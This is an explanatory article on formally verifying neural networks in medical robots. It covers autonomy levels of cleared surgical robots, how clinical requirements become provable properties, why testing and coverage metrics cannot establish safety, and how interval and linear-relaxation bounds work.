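# Formal verification of neural networks in life-critical medical robots

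## What is proved about a neural network, and where do medical robots use one?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. For a neural network, the proof covers every input in a chosen range, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Much of the method comes from computer vision and machine learning, and control engineers have since adopted it for machines that move. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, lists surgical robots, passenger aircraft and autonomous vehicles among the control systems that need safety guarantees.

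### The network as a function

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x, such as pixel values or joint angles, and returns another list f(x). Training sets the function's numerical weights, which then stay fixed until the manufacturer retrains the network.

The calculation runs in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. In many of the networks that researchers verify, that function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Everett uses, the input is x₀ = x, and for each layer k

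zₖ = Wₖxₖ + bₖ  and  xₖ₊₁ = max(0, zₖ).

The matrix Wₖ holds the weights, and the vector bₖ holds the constants. The last layer has no ReLU, so its weighted sums are the output f(x).

A network small enough to check by hand has one input, the measured distance d in millimetres between an instrument tip and the wall of a blood vessel, and one output, the forward speed v in millimetres per second:

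v = max(0, d − 2) − max(0, d − 4).

At 2 mm or less, both ReLUs give zero and the instrument does not move. Between 2 and 4 mm the speed rises with the distance, and beyond 4 mm it stays at 2 mm/s. A working network may have thousands or millions of weights, and nobody can work out its behaviour by reading the formula, as one can here. Proof is still possible because the same input always gives the same output and the whole calculation is open to inspection.

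### Three places for a network

Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) write in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* that learned components do tasks "from classification to control". Medical robots use them for three jobs in that range.

A network can read images or sensors. It takes in an endoscope picture or a scan and outputs a label for the tissue, the outline of an organ or an estimate such as the distance d above. An error misinforms the person or system that acts next. A network can also choose movements. It takes in the robot's state (positions, speeds, forces) and outputs a command to the motors, so an error affects tissue within a fraction of a second. Or it can set doses, as when an insulin pump adjusts its delivery based on recent glucose readings. Dosing errors take effect over hours, but insulin already under the skin cannot be removed. These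 networks also differ greatly in input size, which largely determines what a verifier can achieve. A controller may have ten inputs, while even a modest image has tens of thousands.

### How much the robot does by itself

How much depends on a network's output varies with how closely a person controls the robot. Medical robotics had no standard scale of automation like the one carmakers used for road vehicles, so Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed one with six levels. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, later applied a version of it to the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots.

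| Level | What the robot does | Example from Yang and colleagues | Cleared robots counted by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the user's commands | Teleoperated robot, with or without scaling of the surgeon's motion | (their scale starts at 1) |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the tool while a human keeps continuous control | Virtual fixtures, which act as software guide rails | 42 |
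| 2, task autonomy | Performs a specific task that a human starts | Running suture along a line the surgeon indicates | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates strategies, from which a human selects or which a human approves | Prosthetic leg that adjusts to the wearer's intended movement | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | "Robotic resident" working under an attending surgeon | 0 |
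| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation without a human | Robotic surgeon, in 2017 still science fiction | 0 |

Of the three robots at Level 3, TSolution One mills bone for knee and hip surgery, Mona Lisa 2.0 takes prostate biopsies, and ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles. Each generates a plan for the individual patient.

A robot's level of autonomy does not show whether it contains a neural network. FDA documents recorded machine learning in only two of the 49 robots, Senhance at Level 2 and Cirq at Level 1, and in none of the Level 3 machines. Lee and colleagues found that the learned functions helped to align the patient's body with prior images, steer the endoscope camera and take measurements in three dimensions. Three other manufacturers, including the maker of ARTAS iX, advertised machine learning that their FDA summaries did not mention. Based on the public record up to 2023,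 most of the autonomy in cleared robots came from conventional engineering, and they used machine learning mostly to interpret data. The automatic camera was a mild case of using it to choose movements.

The levels are less firm than they look in the table, and sources disagree about robots that cut bone. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery*, a review of dental implant robots, puts machines that drill the implant site by themselves at Level 2. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One, which mills bone while the surgeon watches, at Level 3. *Surgery 4.0* assigns robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery to Level 4 because the machine alters tissue in a programmed sequence and the surgeon only supervises. The sources differ because the level can depend on who makes the plan or on who does the cutting. Even the large Level 1 group is partly a matter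 of convention, since Yang's group would place a purely teleoperated robot at Level 0.

According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the International Electrotechnical Commission's technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 describes autonomy through four functions rather than a single number: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. This description is more useful for verification because each function corresponds to a component with the inputs and outputs that a proof needs.

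Little has changed recently. In November 2026, Medtronic (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its Hugo robot, which a surgeon operates from a console, for general surgery. In September, the FDA had released draft guidance for robotically assisted surgical devices (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The guidance does not cover autonomous systems, although the agency considers some of the recommendations relevant to them, the insurer Medmarc reports in *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*. A public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices is scheduled for 2 and 3 December 2026, according to the FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026).

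Research is further along than hospital practice. Experimental robots have rejoined cut intestine under supervision and in controlled conditions, which *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, distinguishes from managing an operation or a patient. Medmarc reports that the US health research agency ARPA-H has promised up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including robots that would treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. A proof about a learned controller would matter more for machines like these than for the ones now in hospitals.

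### What a verifier answers

A property is a precise statement of the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this condition". The input region is usually a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output violates the condition. One counterexample refutes the property, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input.

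Everett expresses the question as a minimisation, over the input region, of a function c of the output that is negative exactly when the condition fails. For the condition "speed at most 2 mm/s", c can be 2 − v. If the smallest value of c is zero or more, the property holds for every input in the region. If it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. The toy network passes for all distances from 0 to 20 mm, since the smallest value of 2 − v is zero. It would fail a stricter limit of 1.5 mm/s, with d = 4 mm as one of many counterexamples.

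The exact minimum is hard to find for a large network, so verifiers often compute a bound on it instead. This is why the answer can be "yes", "no" or "unsure". A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may answer "unsure" about a safe network because its bounds are too loose.

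Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unsure" to everything is sound but useless. Completeness only guarantees an answer given enough time, and for a big network that may be longer than anyone is willing to wait. Soundness is the more essential of the two in a medical application. Incompleteness may hold back a good controller, which is less serious than an unsound verifier passing a dangerous controller and appearing to have proved it safe.

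### Four kinds of property

The simplest is an output limit over a box. For a box B and limits a and b,

for all x in B: a ≤ f(x) ≤ b.

A dosing network satisfies a property of this kind if it never commands more than 5 units of insulin per hour for any glucose history within the sensor's range. Engineers can enforce the same limit with less effort by adding a line of ordinary code that caps the network's command. The other kinds of property are harder to enforce this way.

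Local robustness concerns small changes around one particular input x. Where the output is a decision, such as a tissue label, the property is

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε: the decision at x' is the same as at x.

Here ‖x' − x‖ is the size of the change, for which researchers often take the largest change in any single input, and ε is the largest change the property allows. A network that classifies typically computes one score per label and picks the highest. The property therefore says that the score of the original label stays above every other score throughout the region. With four tissue types that makes three minimisations, one for each rival label. Where the output is a quantity such as a speed, the property has a tolerance δ:

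for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε: |f(x') − f(x)| ≤ δ.

The perturbation can stand for sensor noise, an imperfect estimate of the robot's state or a deliberate attack. The largest ε for which the property provably holds is the robustness radius at x, and it can vary considerably between inputs. In the toy network, with δ = 0.3 mm/s, the radius at a reading of 3 mm is 0.3 mm, because the speed there changes by 1 mm/s for each millimetre of distance. At a reading of 1 mm the radius is 1.3 mm, because the speed stays at zero until the reading passes 2 mm. A proof of local robustness at one picture or reading does not cover inputs further away.

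Monotonicity says that the output moves in a known direction when one input rises. For input number i,

for all x, x' in B with x'ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and all other inputs equal: f(x') ≥ f(x).

For insulin, this could mean that a higher glucose reading never leads to a smaller dose, all else being equal. Such a rule is attractive because a clinician can judge it without knowing the right dose for any given patient. Unlike an output limit, it compares two inputs, so a verifier has to analyze two copies of the network together.

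The fourth kind is an operating-envelope constraint. The operating envelope is the range of states and conditions in which the maker intends a device to work and for which it claims guarantees. *The robotic PIANO* asks for something close to this when it recommends that each automated function declare its operating domain, the conditions it requires and its plan for handing control back. An operating-envelope constraint forbids certain commands in certain states. For a set S of states and a set F of forbidden commands,

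for all x in S: f(x) is not in F.

A constraint that depends on location can allow a speed of 2 mm/s in open space and forbid any forward motion near a vessel, whereas an output limit applies the same bound everywhere.

### From a clinical sentence to a formula

Suppose surgeons require that a robot's instrument never advance when it is within 2 mm of the vessel wall. A verifier can't use this requirement until someone decides what "advance" means, which numbers the network receives and how far off the distance measurement can be.

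Let the output v be the commanded speed of the instrument tip along the tool's axis, in mm/s, with forward motion positive. This definition does not count an instrument that slides sideways into the wall as advancing, so choosing it is as much a clinical decision as a technical one. Let the network have three inputs: the measured distance m to the wall, from 0 to 20 mm; the speed r that the surgeon requests at the console, from −5 to 5 mm/s; and the contact force p at the tip, from 0 to 2 newtons. Assume that the measured distance differs from the true one by at most 0.5 mm.

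The requirement speaks of the true distance, but the network only receives the measured one. When the tip is 2 mm from the wall, the sensor may report anything up to 2.5 mm. The property must therefore cover all readings up to 2.5 mm:

for all m in [0, 2.5], r in [−5, 5] and p in [0, 2]: f(m, r, p) ≤ 0.

Because r ranges over every possible request, a proof would hold whatever the surgeon asks for. The robot would then not move forward near the wall even on a direct command, much like a robot with a virtual fixture at Level 1.

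The extra half millimetre is easy to forget, but it changes the result. The toy network above, whose only input is the distance, passes when checked on readings from 0 to 2 mm but fails when the range extends to 2.5 mm. When the tip is 2 mm from the wall, the sensor can report 2.5 mm, and the network then commands 0.5 mm/s forward. Moving both thresholds out by 0.5 mm, to 2.5 and 4.5 mm, fixes this. The verifier cannot check the 0.5 mm figure, which has to come from measurements of the sensor. If the figure is too small, the proof covers too few readings.

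Mistakes can also come from units, because networks rarely work in millimetres. Designers usually rescale each input to a common range, typically 0 to 1 or −0.5 to 0.5, and convert the output back afterwards. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes this rescaling in its method for modelling robot controllers. The designer declares the range of every input and output, together with the range the network uses internally. If that internal range is 0 to 1, the limit of 2.5 mm becomes 2.5/20 = 0.125. A speed range of −5 to 5 mm/s puts standstill at 0.5, so "never advances" becomes "the raw output is at most 0.5". Writing "at most 0" instead would require retreat at full speed whenever the tip comes near the wall.

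### The network alone and the closed loop

The formula just given describes a property of the network alone, that its output is not positive for any input in a specified set. Surgeons care about where the instrument ends up, which depends on the closed loop formed by the network and the body or machine it acts on. The response of that body or machine becomes the network's next input.

The toy network shows how the tip can come too close to the wall even though the network satisfies its property. If the readings are perfect, the vessel stays still, and the tip moves at exactly the commanded speed v for the T seconds between readings, a tip at distance d will be at d − T·v when the network next computes a command. Between 2 and 4 mm the speed is d − 2, so each step multiplies the margin above 2 mm by 1 − T, and the tip never comes closer than 2 mm as long as T is at most one second. But if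 the controller stalls for 1.5 seconds when the tip is 4 mm away, the tip travels 3 mm and stops 1 mm from the wall. A heartbeat that pushes the vessel towards a resting instrument has a similar effect. In both cases the network satisfies its property at every step, because it never commands an advance on a reading of 2 mm or less.

A pump that stays within its hourly dosing limit can still drive a patient's glucose dangerously low, because the harm depends on earlier doses, meals and exercise. Proving anything about the patient requires a plant model (equations for how the robot, the tissue or the patient responds) and an argument that covers many consecutive steps. Everett notes that this is difficult because the network's output affects its next input, so any looseness in the computed bounds compounds over time.

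The control software around the network is an intermediate level. Attala and colleagues use a specialised verifier, Marabou, to check conditions on the network and a general theorem prover, Isabelle, to reason about the program that contains it. By combining the two, they can compare a controller built from a network with a conventional controller that serves as its specification. Their work does not cover the physical side of the robot.

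Xiang and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect engineers to verify every part of an autonomous machine, a task they considered far harder than proving every component of a modern microprocessor correct. Proving selected properties is a more modest aim, and there is some evidence from surgery that it is worthwhile. *Provable Safety in Medical Robotics*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes how proofs about the control of a skull-base surgery robot, made against a physical model of the machine, revealed two errors that testing had missed. One of them could, in some circumstances, cause the hazard that the safety control was meant to prevent. The account does not mention a neural network in that robot.

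## Why can testing not show that a learned controller is safe?

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. A failed test proves that the system has a fault, but a passed test shows correct behaviour only on that one input, so engineers need another reason to trust the system on inputs they did not try. With ordinary software, much of that reason comes from the code itself.

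### What testers of ordinary software rely on

Suppose a programmer writes the vessel-wall rule by hand. If the distance is 2 mm or less, the program sets the speed to zero; otherwise, it calculates the speed from a formula. A reviewer can point to the line that implements the surgeons' requirement. The program has two branches, and testers can check that they have run both. Code coverage is the share of lines or branches that a set of tests runs. The same line handles every distance up to 2 mm, so a test at 1 mm is good evidence of how the program behaves at 0.5 mm and 1.7 mm.

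A conventional program that works on one input may still fail on a similar one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that programs fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and that engineers cannot assume a program responds smoothly to its inputs as a steel beam does to load. But a tester can at least read a conventional program's code to see which inputs it handles the same way.

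A trained network has no line of code that contains the "2 mm" requirement. Its developers influence the rules it learns only indirectly, through the training data and the choice of layers, and if the network meets the requirement at all, the behavior that does so is spread over all the weights. Code coverage is also uninformative, because the program that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU, and this loop is the same for safe and dangerous networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems tested.

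Grouping similar inputs fails because a network has too many groups. Each ReLU is either off (its output is zero) or on, and for any fixed pattern of off and on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Inputs that share a pattern therefore form one group. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰. Many of them never occur, but testers cannot check the rest one by one.

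A small example shows what can hide between tests. Take the toy speed controller from the previous section and add three ReLUs:

v = max(0, d − 2) − max(0, d − 4) + 60·max(0, d − 1) − 120·max(0, d − 1.05) + 60·max(0, d − 1.1).

The new terms cancel everywhere except between 1 and 1.1 mm, where they produce a spike. With the tip 1.05 mm from the vessel wall, the controller commands 3 mm/s forward. Tests at 0.5 mm and 5 mm give 0 and 2 mm/s, which are both correct, and together they switch every ReLU both off and on. The spike is contrived, but ordinary training does not rule out such spikes.

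### Neuron coverage

Pei's group proposed a substitute for code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units (neurons) whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. For a set of tests T and a network with N neurons,

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons n with output(n, x) > t for some x in T) / N.

The random inputs that ran all of the code reached less than 10% neuron coverage, so the new measure at least left room for improvement. The group's tool, DeepXplore, changes an existing input step by step to find inputs that activate idle neurons and also make several networks trained for the same task disagree. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so no person has to judge the outputs. Across 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, the tool found thousands of errors, on average one per second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly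 steered left on a photograph of a road but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version.

These results don't show whether coverage had much to do with finding the errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the deliberate search for wrong answers more likely found them. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the role of coverage by modifying two standard methods of generating error-causing inputs so that they would also raise neuron coverage. They produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more defects in only two of 64 results, and in 33 it correlated with finding fewer. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less realistic, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results.

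*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier study critical of these metrics, using four datasets and nine networks. Coverage-driven tests again found fewer defects than methods that follow the network's gradients, the rates at which its output changes with each input. Networks retrained on examples that raised coverage also did not differ significantly in quality from networks retrained on examples that did not raise it.

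A 2023 refinement of neuron coverage, called NLC, drops the threshold and instead measures how much the neurons' outputs vary over the tests, both individually and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that this makes NLC unusable as a target. Adding tests can lower the score. If two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two more tests at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. On one network it varied by up to 10.42% when Kim's group shuffled the same images. The score also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to tell when they have tested enough.

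Most of the experiments used to argue against neuron coverage count a defect only when a deliberately altered input makes the network give a wrong output. Kim's group object that ordinary inputs near a decision boundary matter at least as much, and add that nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of real faults on which to compare the measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies and still lists the relation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Neuron coverage may yet prove useful for generating tests, but it is weak evidence of safety, since even the toy controller with the spike scores 100% on two tests at a threshold of zero.

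### How many tests would be enough?

Testing every input combination is impractical even for small controllers. Five inputs at 100 levels each give 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ combinations. A computer that runs 1,000 tests a second would finish in about 116 days, which is tolerable. Ten inputs give 10²⁰ combinations, and the same computer would need about three billion years. Even testing every combination would leave gaps between the levels. On a distance scale from 0 to 20 mm, 100 levels are about 0.2 mm apart, so the tests could miss a spike 0.1 mm wide in the controller's output.

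Testers can instead draw inputs at random and settle for a statement about how often the system fails. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose all n do succeed. The largest p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

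After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The spiked controller wrongly advances at 0.5% of distances between 0 and 20 mm, and 100 random tests would miss all of those distances 61% of the time. About 600 tests would give a 95% chance of including at least one.

For a surgical robot, it is natural to count each procedure as one trial. To claim fewer than one failure in a million procedures, the manufacturer needs about three million procedures without a failure. A hospital that performs 1,000 a year would take 3,000 years to reach that number, and 1,000 such hospitals would take three years. If one failure occurs, the manufacturer needs about 4.7 million procedures in total.

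Counting each of the network's decisions as a separate trial would overstate the evidence. A controller that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour of surgery, but these amount to far fewer than 36,000 independent trials because they all involve the same patient and surgeon. The tested procedures must also resemble real use, including difficult patients as often as they occur in practice, and the network must stay the same throughout. Retraining changes many weights at once and can introduce new faults, so a strict count of procedures has to restart whenever the network is retrained.

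### The argument from ultra-reliable software

Engineers had this debate about aircraft long before anyone proposed learned controllers for surgery. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, starts from the reliability required of flight systems, typically a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Software does not wear out, and the same input in the same internal state always gives the same output. Failures look random only because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. If each input independently has probability p of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula behind the 3/n rule.

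A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures on average. To observe one failure, testers would have to run a single copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, and one failure is far too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

Butler and Finelli then considered ways around this. One is to use a statistical model to extrapolate how much a program improves as developers fix its bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the flight requirement after programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

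Another possibility is to run several independently written programs and let them vote. This works only if the programs fail on different inputs, and experiments gave no support for assuming that they do. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure of one version suggests that the input is hard. Networks trained on the same images probably also tend to fail on the same inputs. DeepXplore has a related limitation, because it cannot detect an error that all its networks make.

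Slow systems are an exception, and this matters for drug dosing. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure of a system that just meets the flight requirement depends on how often the system acts in real use. Butler and Finelli give these figures:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
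| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |

An insulin controller that acts every five minutes would need about 380 years of testing on the same assumptions. A small network can run much faster, and at a ten-thousandth of a second per test the time falls to about 139 days. That much computing is feasible, but someone has to supply 120 billion realistic glucose histories and decide for each one whether the dose was right. Only simulated patients could provide so many, and the result would be no more reliable than the simulation. Butler and Finelli warn that checking the answers often takes longer than producing them.

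Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean record. Start with no opinion about the failure rate and watch the system run for t₀ hours without failing. Their Bayesian calculation gives the probability that it survives another t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a controller has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 99% probability of running without failure for the next ten hours, but only a 50% probability for the next 1,000. Even 50% confidence in a billion failure-free hours therefore requires observing a billion failure-free hours first. Strong prior knowledge would shorten the wait, but that knowledge also needs evidence, and a good record with earlier products is usually too short to provide it.

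Debugging has diminishing returns because frequent faults show up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

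According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with it. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although he doubts that doing so is practical in every case.

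How far the aircraft argument applies to surgery depends on how low a failure rate is claimed. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery as an application where humans themselves fail quite often, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 procedures takes about 3,000 procedures without a failure, which is a large but feasible study. Testing can therefore support claims about fairly common complications, but not a claim that a learned controller will practically never push an instrument through an artery.

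### Adversarial examples

Random tests also give little information about the worst input, and for image networks the worst input can be very close to a harmless one. An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the network gets wrong, where x is an input it handles correctly and δ is a small, chosen change, often invisible to people.

The earliest method for finding such changes from a network's gradients, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

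x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

Here y is the correct label and L, the loss, measures how far the network's output is from it. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker increases the loss. The method shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent starts from a small random change and repeats such steps, keeping the total change within a set limit, until the network mislabels the image or time runs out.

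Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a grey image has 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the score for "vessel" is a weighted sum of the pixel values in which every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting each pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction changes the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the shifts have the same size but random directions, they mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by only about 0.01. A tester could therefore add random noise of this size thousands of times, see the label hold every time, and wrongly conclude that no change of that size can alter it.

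Retraining on the examples found repairs only a narrow range of errors. In experiments by Yang, Shi and colleagues, retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the errors that coverage-driven tests had found, and the reverse also failed. A search that finds no errors is also weak evidence of safety, because a stronger search may find some. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe how a verifier can instead rule out adversarial examples near an input by proving local robustness. The same tools can measure sensitivity, the smallest change in a single input that alters the decision. For a controller with ten inputs, this shows which sensor's errors matter most.

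Adversarial examples are a poor guide to how often a network will fail in the operating room, because nobody expects deliberate tampering with the endoscope's images, and ordinary sensor noise will very rarely alter an image in the particular way that causes an error. But they show that a network can treat similar inputs differently, so testers cannot assume that a result for one image holds for similar images.

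### Another hospital, another camera

A network can also fail without a worst-case input, because the patients or the equipment have changed since training and testing. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers have no method for predicting its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Suppose a network fails once in 100 procedures on patients with scar tissue from earlier surgery, and never on anyone else. At the hospital where the manufacturer tests it, 1% of patients have such scars, so the overall failure rate is one in 10,000. A second hospital specialises in repeat operations, and 40% of its patients have scars, so its failure rate is one in 250. That is 40 times as high, although the network has not changed and the original tests were accurate. If the manufacturer knows about the scars, it can test these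 patients separately and recalculate the rate for any hospital, but it cannot do this for a dangerous difference between patients that nobody thought to record.

A new camera is harder to deal with because it can change every image at once. Colours, sharpness and lighting may combine in ways that never occurred in the tests, and then reweighting the old results will not help. The driving network that steered into the guardrail failed on a darker image, and a different endoscope lamp could cause the same kind of change. Unusual anatomy can also produce combinations of distance, angle and force that were missing from the training data.

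Ruling out a worst-case failure requires showing that no input in a stated region, however rare, breaks the property. Under changed conditions, safety also depends on which inputs occur and how often. A proof over a region still holds in the second hospital if the inputs there fall inside the region, but a failure rate measured in the first hospital may not carry over. The proof does not guarantee that inputs will stay inside the region, and for images it is hard even to describe a region that contains everything a new camera might record. Probabilistic certificates, which bound how often a property fails, depend on the assumed distribution of inputs much as test results do.

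### What testing does well

Testing exercises the real device, so a bench test might reveal faults that a proof about the network alone cannot, such as a stalled controller like the one in the previous section, a slack cable, a mislabelled sensor or an error in the compiled code. Littlewood and Strigini think the more fundamental problem with proofs is that they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

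Tests can also expose faults that engineers did not think to specify. A verifier checks only the properties they wrote down, whereas a surgeon who tries the robot on a tissue model may notice that the instrument trembles or pauses at an awkward moment. Failure reports from devices in use provide similar evidence. Testing also needs no plant model, the mathematical description of the physical system being controlled, so it can be done even where no one can write equations for how the tissue responds.

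In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a review of 46 studies, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) consider testing unable to give comprehensive guarantees for learned systems, but they also list limited real-world validation as a persistent gap in research on formal methods. For a medical robot, it makes sense to prove the few properties whose violation would be catastrophic and rare, and to use tests to measure the overall failure rate and check the assumptions behind the proofs, such as the 0.5 mm sensor error in the vessel-wall property.

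## How does a verifier bound the output for every input at once?

A verifier carries out the network's calculation on whole ranges of numbers instead of one input at a time, which gives limits on the output that hold for every input in the region. Most verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others it cannot. If the entire set satisfies the condition, the property holds. If part of the set violates it, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the violating outputs. Such methods are therefore sound but incomplete, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes.

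A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods work. Let x₁ and x₂ be two sensor readings, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let the output y be a commanded speed in mm/s:

a = x₁ + x₂,  b = x₁ − x₂,  y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) starts its worked example with the same two units. Suppose the manufacturer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 3 mm/s or, better, 2.5 mm/s.

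### Interval propagation

The simplest method, interval propagation, calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number the network computes, layer by layer. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each number multiplied by a positive weight and the lower limit of each number multiplied by a negative weight. To find the lower limit, it does the reverse.

In the example, a lies between −2 and 2. So does b, which is largest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The ReLU turns both ranges into 0 to 2, and adding them gives

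0 ≤ y ≤ 4.

This proves a speed limit of 4 mm/s and leaves 3 mm/s undecided.

The network never commands more than 2 mm/s. When both units are on, y = a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is on, y equals a or b alone, which is also at most 2. The interval bound is twice as high because it adds the largest value of a to the largest value of b. No input produces both, since a reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1 and b reaches 2 only if x₂ is −1. Interval propagation treats a and b as independent although they share the same inputs. This is called the dependency problem, and it gets worse with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

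Interval bound propagation needs only two forward passes through the network, according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that the bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but that a suitable training objective makes the network adapt so that they become tight. The training starts with tiny perturbations and gradually enlarges them. It is sensitive to this schedule, and finding a good one for a new dataset can take many experiments. For a controller already trained in the ordinary way, a verifier usually needs a method with tighter bounds.

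### A straight line above the ReLU

Linear relaxation avoids much of the dependency problem by keeping each bound as a formula in the inputs for as long as possible. The weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need linear bounds.

Suppose the verifier has bounded the input z of a ReLU between l and u. If l is zero or more, the unit is always on and ReLU(z) = z. If u is zero or less, it is always off and ReLU(z) = 0. The verifier can represent the unit exactly in both cases. It has to approximate only when l is negative and u is positive, and researchers call such a unit unstable.

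The graph of the ReLU between l and u consists of a flat piece followed by a rising piece. It starts at the point (l, 0) and ends at (u, u). Because the graph bends upwards, the straight line through these two end points lies on or above it everywhere in between. The line rises by u over a distance of u − l, which gives the upper bound

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For both units in the example, interval propagation has given l = −2 and u = 2. The bound becomes ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 1, and so

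y ≤ (0.5a + 1) + (0.5b + 1) = 0.5(a + b) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x₂ cancels because the verifier adds the formulas before putting in any numbers, whereas interval propagation puts in the numbers first. The new bound proves the limit of 3 mm/s.

The bound is too loose to show that the output stays within 2.5 mm/s, although it always does. The bound also leaves a limit of 1.5 mm/s undecided, even though the input (1, 0) exceeds it with an output of 2 mm/s. To settle such cases, a verifier has to find a counterexample or split the problem into smaller parts.

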